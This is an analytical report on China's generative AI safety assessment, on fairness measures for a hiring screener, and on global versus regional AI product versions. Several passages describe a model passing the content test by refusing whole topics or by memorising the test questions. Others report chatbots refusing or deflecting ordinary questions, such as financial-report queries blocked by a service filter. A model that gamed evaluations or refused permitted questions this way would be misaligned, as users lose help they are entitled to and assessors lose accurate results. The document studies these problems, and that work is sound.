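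A separate 90% minimum for each risk would close this gap, but it would need larger samples. A random sample of 1,000 from the bank above contains about 25 questions on gender. A model that fails only 5% of questions on every risk would still have about a 13% chance of scoring below 90% on gender. Across the 17 risks with 50 questions each in the bank, it would have about a 90% chance of falling below the minimum on at least one. Assessors could reduce this problem by asking several hundred questions about each risk, at much greater cost.

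An easier improvement would be to publish the results for each risk, even if the pass mark remained an average. Buyers and researchers could then see whether a chatbot that scored 95% had failed a few questions on many subjects or nearly all the questions on one. The usefulness of these results would still depend on consistent marking, since providers write their own criteria.

### Why a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything

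A chatbot that replied "I can't discuss that" to every question would score very well on two of the three banks despite being useless, like the all-clear model that told every patient they were healthy. Its qualified rate could be 100%, because a polite refusal contains no discriminatory or political content, and it would refuse everything in the must-refuse bank.

The must-answer question bank prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing every question. It covers nine subjects related to China, including its political system, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot may refuse at most 5% of these questions.

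This also discourages crude keyword rules. A model trained to refuse any question containing the word "women" would decline requests for hateful jokes, but also questions about women's health or the history of women's education. The must-answer bank should contain some of these harmless questions.

But the limit is again an average, so a model can refuse every question on one topic and still pass. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on gender, a model that refuses all 20 and answers everything else has a refusal rate of 4%. It would pass about 95% of random samples of 300. If it also refused every question about age, the rate would rise to 8% and it would probably fail.

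The provider of a model that often gives sexist answers could raise its qualified rate by training it to avoid gender altogether, and the model could still pass the must-answer test. Users would no longer see sexist answers, but they would get no help with questions about maternity leave or pay discrimination.

Providers of specialised models have more freedom because they can leave unrelated topics out of the must-answer bank and put them in the must-refuse bank. A cookery chatbot could reasonably refuse to discuss history, for example. But a provider could also describe a broad service as specialised and use the exception to avoid difficult subjects.

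The test also does not measure how good the answers are. "Refusal" is not among the seven terms the standard defines, so an assessor must decide whether a reply such as "this is a complex issue with many aspects" counts as a refusal. If it does not, a model can pass with answers that tell users almost nothing.

### Who writes and marks the test

Companies that have to pass the test helped write it. The standard's preface lists 41 drafting organisations. More than half are companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, and the others include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and several universities. Publishing this list makes the process more open than that of the European committee on AI standards, whose membership is confidential, but the preface does not record who proposed the pass marks or why.

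The companies had an interest in a test they could pass. The state bodies had an interest in strict control of political content, and the design partly reflects this. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, argues that this approach to AI safety puts the regime's political security first, though it also protects users.

The standard's numerical requirements give this some support. Providers must keep a library of forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each risk to socialist core values and 100 for each type of discrimination. Most of the must-answer topics are about China. But the content bank must contain slightly more questions on discrimination than on socialist core values. The standard therefore devotes considerable space to discrimination but allows a model to perform poorly on it.

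The provider can also assess its own model, as it could under a February 2024 version of the requirements, also translated by CSET. The 2025 standard encourages providers to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to fix known problems, but if the final test uses the same questions, a high score may only show that the model has learned those answers.

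Woo, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found that specialised agencies help AI companies prepare for and pass the assessment. Telecomlive's summary of the Journal's report, *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, compares them to test-prep services. Their existence suggests that companies take the assessment seriously and that passing requires some work, but it doesn't show whether the preparation makes a model safer with questions outside the test.

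### Testing and enforcement in practice

The number of approved services has grown quickly. By the end of March 2025, providers had filed 346 generative AI services with China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The latest notice from the regulator (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October. It gives no test scores and no count of failed applications, so the growth could mean that models have improved, that providers prepare better or that officials are lenient.

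Many apps do not go through the full filing process. If an app directly uses a model that has already completed it, the provider only has to register the app with the local internet authority. Providers had registered 955 apps or features this way by the end of October. The app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. This avoids repeated testing, but an app can behave differently from the model it uses. For example, a dating app could instruct a model to rank people by their home province, which the original assessment might never have covered.

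Live chatbots also have filters that the test of the raw model leaves out. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) studied Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. The researchers wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls and put each one to every chatbot five times in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They also intercepted traffic between the browser and the company's servers, which let them see text that the chatbot generated but the browser did not show.

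The researchers found filters on users' questions, on the models' answers and on web searches. Four of the services consistently blocked the same questions. Filters on answers were much less consistent, and some let nearly complete answers reach the user's computer before the service removed them from view.

The study took place before the 2025 standard came into force, but the February 2024 requirements already included the 90% test on raw output. The study suggests that providers do not consider a model's own training reliable enough. A model that just meets the pass mark could give a prohibited answer to 100 of 1,000 test questions. That would be a serious risk for a company that answers millions of questions a day.

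Filters also weaken the protection against excessive refusal. A model might answer a harmless question about ethnic customs during the assessment, but a keyword filter could block the same question in the live service. The must-answer test would not detect the block if the assessor tested only the model. Ablove and colleagues chose questions to trigger political censorship, so their results do not measure how often filters block discriminatory content or ordinary questions about gender.

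After launch, officials mostly police content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (September 2026) reported that a national campaign had removed over 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps. The regulator said that Doubao, Qwen and two other major chatbots had tightened their review of training data and outputs. The campaign's listed targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, and did not include discrimination.

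App stores provide another check. Xinhua reported that the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo had introduced stricter vetting and were rechecking existing apps. In November, TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reported that Apple had added a page where developers can submit declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China. These checks make it harder to distribute an app without the right paperwork, but a store cannot learn from a filing number how the model treats women or older people.

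This evidence partly resolves the doubt CSET's translators raised about enforcement. Filing clearly affects what companies do before launch, and the regulator can put pressure on them afterwards. There is much less evidence that anyone enforces the provisions on discrimination. A provider with limited time would have good reason to prioritize political content, where a single bad answer could attract official attention, and to rely on average test results for the rest.

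## One hiring model scored under each definition of fairness

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs through the hiring screener, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. In group A, 300 applicants (50%) are qualified, and in group B, 120 (30%) are. Researchers call these percentages the groups' base rates. With one cut-off score for everyone, the screener selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

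| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 96 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 56 |
| Qualified and rejected | 60 | 24 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 240 | 224 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

A real employer could not split the rejected applicants into qualified and unqualified.

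The screener satisfies equalised odds exactly and is equally accurate for both groups. But its selection-rate ratio is 38/50, or 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. It also fails predictive parity, because four in five of the people it selects from group A are qualified, compared with fewer than two in three from group B.

The gap in selection rates is too large to blame on chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the following statistic is at least 1.96:

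$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $s$ is a group's selection rate, $n$ is its number of applicants, and $\hat p$ is the overall selection rate, 45.2%. The result is about 3.7.

European courts have no fixed ratio to apply. The demographic disparity for group B is about 12 percentage points, because B applicants make up 45% of those rejected and 34% of those selected. China's tests for generative AI check answers one at a time for harmful content, so they would not show any of these figures.

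### Selecting eight more people from group B

If the employer selects eight more B applicants, it selects 160 of 400, or 40%, and the ratio reaches 0.80. The effect on the other measures depends on how many of the eight are qualified.

| Group B | Original | None of the eight qualified | Four qualified | All eight qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
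| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 83% | 87% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 23% | 21% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 60% | 62.5% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% | 80% | 82% |

In every case the screener no longer satisfies equalised odds, because each extra person raises one of the two rates for group B. It also remains far from predictive parity. The gap in selection rates is still about 3.1 standard errors, so an applicant could use it as evidence in court.

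The employer could also reach 0.80 by rejecting 15 more people from group A, which would help nobody in group B. A better ratio at the interview stage also may not carry over to hiring. If the employer hired every qualified person the original screener selected, it would hire 40% of A applicants and 24% of B applicants, a ratio of 0.60. Adding the eight extra interviews, four of them with qualified people, would raise that ratio only to 0.625.

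The simplest way to add the eight is to lower the cut-off for group B alone. If the groups are defined by race or sex, this is disparate treatment in the United States, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans separate cut-offs. A lower cut-off for everyone avoids that problem. If it selected 90% of qualified and 40% of unqualified applicants in each group, the ratio would rise to 0.85, but the employer would have to interview 610 people instead of 452.

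In the EU, a separate cut-off might count as positive action, meaning measures to prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. Equality law lets member states adopt such measures within limits. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to adequately qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better-qualified rivals. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented. *Badeck* offers some support for a separate cut-off because the screener only decides who gets an interview. But Hesse acted under a law it had passed, which a software provider that lowered the cut-off on its own initiative might not have.

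### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found an equation that explains why the screener can't satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity. Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$. The number of true positives is $TPR \cdot p \cdot n$, and the number of false positives is $FPR \cdot (1-p) \cdot n$. The positive predictive value, $PPV$, is the share of selected people who are true positives, so the ratio of false to true positives is

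$$\frac{1-PPV}{PPV} = \frac{FPR\,(1-p)}{TPR\;p}$$

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity, in which $TPR$ is the same as one minus the false-negative rate:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot TPR$$

If two groups have the same $PPV$ and the same $TPR$ but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, according to the records. A score that satisfied predictive parity therefore had to produce unequal error rates.

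The identity also shows what the screener would need to achieve predictive parity. To reach a $PPV$ of 80% in group B while still selecting 80% of the qualified applicants, it would have to cut its false positives from 56 to 24, a false-positive rate of about 8.6%. It would then select only 120 group B applicants, and the selection-rate ratio would fall to 0.60. If it kept the 56 false positives, a $PPV$ of 80% would require selecting 224 qualified applicants, but group B has only 120.

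Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 70%, for example, 70% are qualified.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in each group.
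- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. This limit applies however the scores are produced, including by a human recruiter. Calibration matters because without it, people with the same score have different chances of being qualified depending on their group. An employer who noticed that the screener's recommendations were less reliable for group B, for example, would have a reason to treat group B candidates differently from others with the same score.

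A provider that starts with calibrated scores would usually have to give up the equal error rates in this example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score with the same base rates, 50% and 30%. Whenever both groups have the same cut-off, a larger share of unqualified people in the 50% group are false positives, and a smaller share of its qualified people are false negatives.

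The four-fifths ratio conflicts with equalised odds for a simpler reason. When error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates:

$$s_A - s_B = (p_A - p_B)(TPR - FPR) = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$$

The better the screener distinguishes qualified from unqualified people, the larger this gap becomes. A perfect screener would satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity, but it would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.60.

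### Approximate fairness

The theorems rule out exact equality, but regulators and developers may accept small differences. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, calculated how much room a margin of error creates. If false-positive rates, false-negative rates and accuracy may each differ between groups by up to $\gamma$, and base rates differ by $\epsilon_p$, the share of possible error-rate combinations that can meet all three limits is

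$$\frac{4\gamma}{\epsilon_p} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{\epsilon_p^2}$$

With a margin of 5 percentage points and the base rates in this example, the share is 75%. The screener already meets these three limits exactly. If positive predictive value replaces accuracy and group A's results stay the same, no model can bring all three differences within 5 points.

A margin of 7 points would be enough. For example, the screener could select 104 qualified and 37 unqualified people from group B, which gives a true-positive rate of 87%, a false-positive rate of 13% and a positive predictive value of 74%. But the screener would have to classify 87% of group B applicants correctly, compared with 80% of group A applicants, and the selection-rate ratio would fall to about 0.70.

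Bell and colleagues also looked for approximately fair selections in five real datasets. In one set of Ukrainian exam results, the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, and no selection met the limits. In American census data on commuting, base rates differed between racial groups by as much as 21 points, but suitable selections existed as long as the model picked between 5% and 55% of people. Even where fair selections exist, an employer might not be able to find them, because the researchers' program was given everyone's true outcome, which a screener has to predict.

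Even with a margin, a large difference in base rates limits how close the groups' average scores can be. A result in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) implies that if each group's average score is within 3 points of its base rate, the average scores in this example must differ by at least 14 points.

The theorems also assume that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can be compatible when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Applicants might take a course if they know that the screener gives higher scores for the skill it teaches. That could help over several years of hiring, but it can't change who is qualified among the 1,000 people who have already applied.

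### When the base rates are wrong

The 30% figure for group B may reflect biased records. Suppose 200 B applicants are qualified, but the records count only 120 because managers underrated people like the other 80. If the screener selects 20% of those 80, it finds 112 of the 200 qualified people, or 56%, compared with 80% in group A. The screener would satisfy equalised odds according to the records, even though it missed far more qualified people in group B. The true base rates would also be equal, so the theorems would not rule out a screener that met all the measures.

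Chouldechova raises the same problem for COMPAS. The data record whether police caught someone reoffending, and in the figures she cites, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, comparing error rates could be misleading.

Adjusting the data until the base rates match does not solve this. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who used a large experiment on age discrimination in hiring. After they equalised the base rates, their models looked unbiased on the usual measures, but a disparity of 10 percentage points remained once they corrected biased labels in the test data. In some conditions, the measured discrimination changed direction.

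Some American lenders nevertheless treat recorded base rates as a justification. In *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a lawyer described comparing a model's predictions with each group's past default rates. If the model did not widen the existing gap, the institution considered its fair-lending risk low. An employer that followed this reasoning could accept a ratio of 0.60 in the hiring example, because the recorded base rates have the same ratio.

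### Better features and better job criteria

More informative data about applicants can reduce some of these conflicts but worsen others. Suppose new data let the screener select 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups. The gap in positive predictive value would shrink from 17 points to 11, but the selection-rate ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.68, further below the four-fifths guideline. The employer would also have better evidence that the tool, now more accurate, was related to the job, which matters if an applicant challenges it.

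Removing a feature sometimes helps more. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a hypothetical algorithm that recommends hiring 60 men and 40 women. Without the applicants' university subject, which served as a proxy for sex, it recommends 50 of each, and the average expected profit per candidate stays at $200,000.

Changing the job criterion can improve every measure at once because it changes the base rates. Suppose the employer had defined "qualified" as having five years of unbroken experience, but a skills test proved a better measure of who can do the work. If 50% of A applicants and 45% of B applicants pass the test, and the screener's error rates stay the same, it selects 50% of group A and 47% of group B. The ratio of selection rates is 0.94, and the positive predictive values are 80% and 77%.

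Even a small change in the criterion could be enough to reach four-fifths. If 134 B applicants counted as qualified instead of 120, the ratio would just pass 0.80. An employer may be tempted to redefine "qualified" until the ratio passes, so it needs evidence that the new criterion reflects the job. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) offers questions that could help providers prepare for the AI Act. These cover which features a provider assumes will predict job performance, what the system's objective is, and why the provider chose it.

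A shortlist's effect on diversity also depends on how the hiring manager chooses from it. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) simulated a screener followed by a hiring manager. The most diverse hires came from a method that shortlisted equal numbers of men and women and minimised the difference in the scores the manager was likely to give them. But that method uses applicants' sex to choose the shortlist, so it would be legally risky for an American employer.

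### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

An employer may also be able to use an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in selection rates, known in American disparate-impact law as a less discriminatory alternative. In the hiring example, a model that selected the same people from group A, but 100 qualified and 60 unqualified people from group B, would be 80% accurate with a ratio of 0.80. The totals are the same as when four of the eight extra people were qualified, but a provider might reach them with a single cut-off for everyone.

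Such models can exist because training involves arbitrary choices, like the order in which an algorithm processes the data. Two training runs can produce models that make the same number of mistakes, but about different people.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows when an alternative with no gap in selection rates is mathematically possible. In the hiring example, a screener that selected every qualified applicant and only 80 unqualified ones, all from group B, would select half of each group. It would make 80 mistakes about 1,000 people, for an accuracy of 92%. The real screener is only 80% accurate, so in principle an alternative could close the gap without losing accuracy. But Laufer and colleagues caution that developers may not be able to train a model that is mathematically possible.

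They also proved that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable. Getting close to it is much easier, at least for a firm with full information about its applicants. In an experiment on a standard census dataset, they retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of the training data and picked the version with the smallest gap. On new data, this reduced the gap on average without any loss of performance.

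In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues tested how long such a search is worth continuing. On credit and housing data, after about 60 models, each new one brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. A provider could therefore try retraining without building many models, though a small gain might mean that it should change the features or the criterion instead. These experiments do not show how often a hiring tool has a better alternative.

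The answer also depends on how much accuracy a company will give up. Even if none of the eight extra B applicants were qualified, the screener's overall accuracy would fall only from 80% to 79.2%. Black and colleagues, who interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending, found that some firms developed thousands of models and chose the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. Others allowed no loss and would have rejected this change. Many firms looked for fairer models only by removing one feature at a time and retraining. Fear of disparate-treatment claims discouraged firms from using more effective methods, although some were comfortable using demographic data to choose among finished models.

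Rejected applicants have a harder time looking for alternatives. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that straightforward searches need access to the trained model or much of its training data, which applicants rarely have before a lawsuit. Even if they get the data, a model can look better than the employer's only because it was fitted to those records. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that a court ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants too.

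The same caution applies to a provider's own search. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4 million applications that pymetrics' models scored between 2018 and 2022. pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before release, and across all positions its models recommended Black applicants at 90% of the rate for white applicants. But about 11% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. This may be because the applicants for a particular job differed from the volunteers on whom pymetrics had tested the model.

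## Choosing between one global version and regional versions

Once a provider knows which rules apply to its product, it can build one version for every market, build regional versions, or stay out of some markets. A single version avoids duplicate work but has to meet all the rules at once. With regional versions, the provider can meet each rule only where the law requires it, but it has to build, test and maintain several products.

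### When one version is cheaper

Suppose the provider of the hiring screener has clients in the EU and 400 more elsewhere, and a European rule requires it to change the product. Its yearly gain from staying in the EU is roughly

$$R - C - \min(vN,\ F)$$

Here $R$ is its profit in the EU before compliance costs, $C$ is the cost of offering a compliant version there, and $N$ is the number of clients elsewhere. Giving those clients the compliant version too costs $v$ per client, including any lost sales, while keeping a separate version for them costs $F$ in total. One global version is cheaper if $vN$ is less than $F$. If the whole sum is negative, the provider is better off leaving the EU.

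In this invented example, $C$ is €1 million and $v$ is €2,000.

| | Change to an output filter | Change in training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate version for other clients ($F$) | €0.1 million | €1.5 million |
| Compliant version for everyone ($vN$) | €0.8 million | €0.8 million |
| Cheaper option | Regional versions | One global version |
| Gain from staying if EU profit is €3 million | €1.9 million | €1.2 million |
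| Gain from staying if EU profit is €1.5 million | €0.4 million | −€0.3 million |

The same rule can therefore lead a developer to make regional versions, release one global version or withdraw from the market, depending on which part of the product has to change and how much the market is worth.

Some costs are easier to spread across markets than others. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites an estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. A provider that builds this system for the EU can reuse much of it elsewhere, so $v$ is low. Human oversight costs more to extend, because more customers may need more overseers. The value of $v$ can even be negative if buyers elsewhere prefer products that meet European rules. In Australia and New Zealand, for example, buyers treat the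 EU's CE mark as a sign of quality.

The formula applies only if one product can satisfy every rule. If two rules conflict, the provider has to either build separate versions, whatever they cost, or give up a market.

### Which parts of a product can differ

Providers can adapt an AI product at several layers. The deepest is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

| Layer | What a regional version takes | If someone else runs a copy of the model |
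|---|---|---|
| Weights | New data and a new training run | The change goes with the copy |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | A shorter training run and new tests | The change goes with the copy |
| System prompt | A different set of instructions | The change stays behind |
| Output filter | Different settings or a separate program | The change stays behind |
| Documentation | Another set of documents | The new provider may need its own |
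| Availability | Blocking users by location | A block on the service does not affect the copy |

Siegmann and Anderljung call a split near the start of development "early forking". A provider might have to fork early to make a model robust to distribution shift, since that can require new training data. By contrast, one extra line on the screen is enough to tell European users of a chatbot that they are talking to an AI system. Early forking costs more because the provider loses economies of scale and may need to build and test every later improvement twice.

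### The Brussels effect and the race to the weakest rule

The legal scholar Anu Bradford made the best-known argument for expecting one strict version. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) explained how EU standards spread to other countries without those countries agreeing to them. Companies may follow European rules worldwide because that is cheaper than following several sets of rules, which is the "de facto" Brussels effect. Foreign governments may also copy the rules, which is the "de jure" effect.

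In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the de facto effect:

- The jurisdiction has a consumer market too large for global companies to give up.
- It has institutions capable of writing and enforcing rules.
- It has the political will to make those rules strict.
- The rules target something that cannot easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, but investors can take their money elsewhere.
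- Companies find it impractical or unprofitable to divide production between markets.

The last condition explains why companies follow some European rules globally and others only in Europe. The obstacle to dividing production can be legal, as when a global merger cannot go ahead country by country. It can be technical, when a company cannot easily separate its services by region, or economic, when a company would lose economies of scale by making separate versions. Some companies could divide production but prefer a uniform brand.

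Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They thought a de facto effect was likely for some high-risk systems, especially medical devices. They also thought it reasonably likely for the accuracy and robustness requirements, provided that meeting them changed the underlying model, had mainly fixed costs and did not make the product much worse for buyers elsewhere. They expected less effect on credit scoring, where companies already adapt to national rules.

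They also noticed that the European proposal could work against a global version because it required training data to suit the place where a system is used. If regulators interpreted this strictly, a screener for German employers might need German data, and its provider would have little reason to sell the same model in Texas.

The opposing view is that competition between countries weakens rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule, companies choose to comply, evade it or withdraw, and the government decides how strictly to enforce it. Companies can play governments off against one another, and regulators may end up serving the industry. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off for governments and companies between regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation,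 in which those rules diverge.

Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries set their own rules on what matters most to them and cooperate on the rest. They consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. They also see a danger of something similar to a full race to the weakest rule, in which every country would relax its requirements to keep companies from leaving. Some later events fit their account, including the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties and Colorado's replacement of its AI law. However, the EU gave late technical standards as one reason for its delay, so competition for investment may not be the main cause.

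The two accounts make these predictions about providers:

| | Rule that a filter can meet | Rule that requires different training |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels effect | A regional version, unless the provider wants a uniform brand | The strict version worldwide |
| Race to the weakest rule | A filter only where the law requires it, and no stronger than enforcement demands | The lax version worldwide, with the strict market waiting, going without or relaxing its rule |

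A filter that runs only in Europe is poor evidence for either account, because both predict it. Rules that affect training are a better test.

### Products adapted or withheld in Europe

Two examples from outside AI regulation fit the theory about layers. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. A charging port is part of the hardware, so separate models would have complicated manufacturing. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Tesla, which used a software update to reduce its Autopilot driver-assistance functions in Europe after a 2018 rule change but left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

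Companies sometimes make a change worldwide even when they could easily limit it to one region. Google and Facebook applied the EU's voluntary code on online hate speech worldwide, although websites can moderate content by country. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a few large companies can coordinate more easily on such a policy, so that none loses out to a competitor.

Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. This fits the prediction that markets with strict rules get products late or not at all. But "legal uncertainty" could refer to privacy or competition law as well as the AI Act, and a company may have commercial reasons to launch at home first. These cases also do not involve a particular definition of accuracy, robustness or fairness.

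Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, according to Lancieri and colleagues, so withdrawal is not always a move towards weaker rules. Bradford observes that companies have not adopted China's stricter online speech rules globally because their customers would not accept the values behind them. However strict a rule is, a company will therefore apply it worldwide only if customers elsewhere will tolerate it.

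### Who signed the European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a better test of how AI companies respond to European demands. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all providers of such models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

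Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The later list is shorter, but companies did not necessarily withdraw, because the Commission warns that some signatures may not appear immediately.

Most of the leading American developers have accepted the code, which is hard to explain if companies always choose the weakest available rule. But they had a practical reason to sign, since signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance in other ways, as xAI must for transparency and copyright.

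A signature also does not establish that users outside Europe benefit. When a provider tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release, the results apply to the same weights in every country, but the provider could prepare a model documentation form for Europe alone. xAI signed the chapter on safety and not the one on documentation, although cost alone might lead a reluctant company to do the reverse. This is only one company, however, and the copyright chapter requires more than paperwork.

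Companies' published documents show less European influence so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers around the world use terms from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in their privacy policies. The AI Act had left "only faint traces", and only Mistral, a French company, mentioned it explicitly. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because most of the Act had not taken effect and companies might not describe their compliance in a privacy policy.

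### Chinese models at home and abroad

Chinese models show most clearly what happens to a strict local rule when a product goes abroad. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so researchers can compare a company's own service with the same model running elsewhere. China's 90% content test applies to a model's raw output, which gives developers a reason to train models to follow the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that foreign companies would adopt Chinese rules globally, partly because many already made separate products for China, but they thought the rules might spread through Chinese companies' exports.

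In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested 20 models on questions about companies' annual reports, such as a firm's total revenue. Moonshot AI's own service rejected as "high risk" 20 questions sent to its model Kimi K2.6. When Spörer sent the same requests through another company's service, the model answered all 20.

Eight of the refused questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another six were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Because the model could answer every question, the refusals probably came from a filter on Moonshot's service. The comparison covers only one model and 20 questions, so it does not show how common such differences are. Excluding those 20, the study recorded only 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts across eight Chinese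 models.

Filters also vary greatly between services that operate under the same Chinese rules. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested services with 240 questions, including translations, and counted how many each service blocked at least once.

| Service | Questions blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's chatbot | 186 | 78% |
| Kimi | 117 | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37% |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% |
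| Doubao | 14 | 6% |

The count covers blocking by filters, not refusals by the models, so Doubao's low figure does not mean it fully answered 94% of the questions. In one case, Qwen's model correctly named China's leader, but the website replaced the answer with a content warning. A foreign company that ran the model without the filter could have shown its users the answer.

Other restrictions are in the weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 avoided political questions about China even when people ran it on their own computers. They collected questions on 96 sensitive topics from social media and another language model, removed any that one of three non-Chinese models flagged as harmful, and kept about 10,030 that R1 would not answer properly. Because they kept only these questions, the total does not measure how often R1 avoids sensitive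 questions in general.

R1 explicitly refused only 2.7% of these questions and answered the rest with standard positive statements about China. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the restriction. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, compared answers to 145 political questions and found that Chinese models refused more often than foreign ones and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gaps were smaller on less sensitive questions, so differences in the companies' technology or markets cannot fully explain them.

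Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, made a stricter comparison by giving ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models, even those with published weights, were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express opinions, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government.

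General caution would not explain why a model treats the same request differently by country, so this design rules out the simplest alternative explanation. The design cannot show whether Chinese law caused the difference, because developers in China also use different training data and methods. Liu and colleagues add that their experiments cannot separate restrictions in the model's weights from those in the surrounding service. The R1 study is stronger evidence on that point.

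These results support the idea that rules built into training apply in more places than rules enforced by filters. However, the rules here come from Chinese law, and users abroad may not want the strict version. DeepSeek probably could have released a different version too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups fine-tuned R1 to answer political questions while keeping its reasoning ability, without training a model from scratch. That suggests DeepSeek's reasons for publishing a single version were commercial or legal rather than technical.

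One country's content rules can also affect models built elsewhere, even if no developer decides to adopt them. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found more than three million Chinese-language documents with state-coordinated media content in CulturaX, a public training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. The models were therefore probably trained on this material, but the result doesn't show that their answers take the same positions. A provider that builds a single global model should check its training data for state-coordinated content, especially if it wants to sell to US agencies that require political neutrality.

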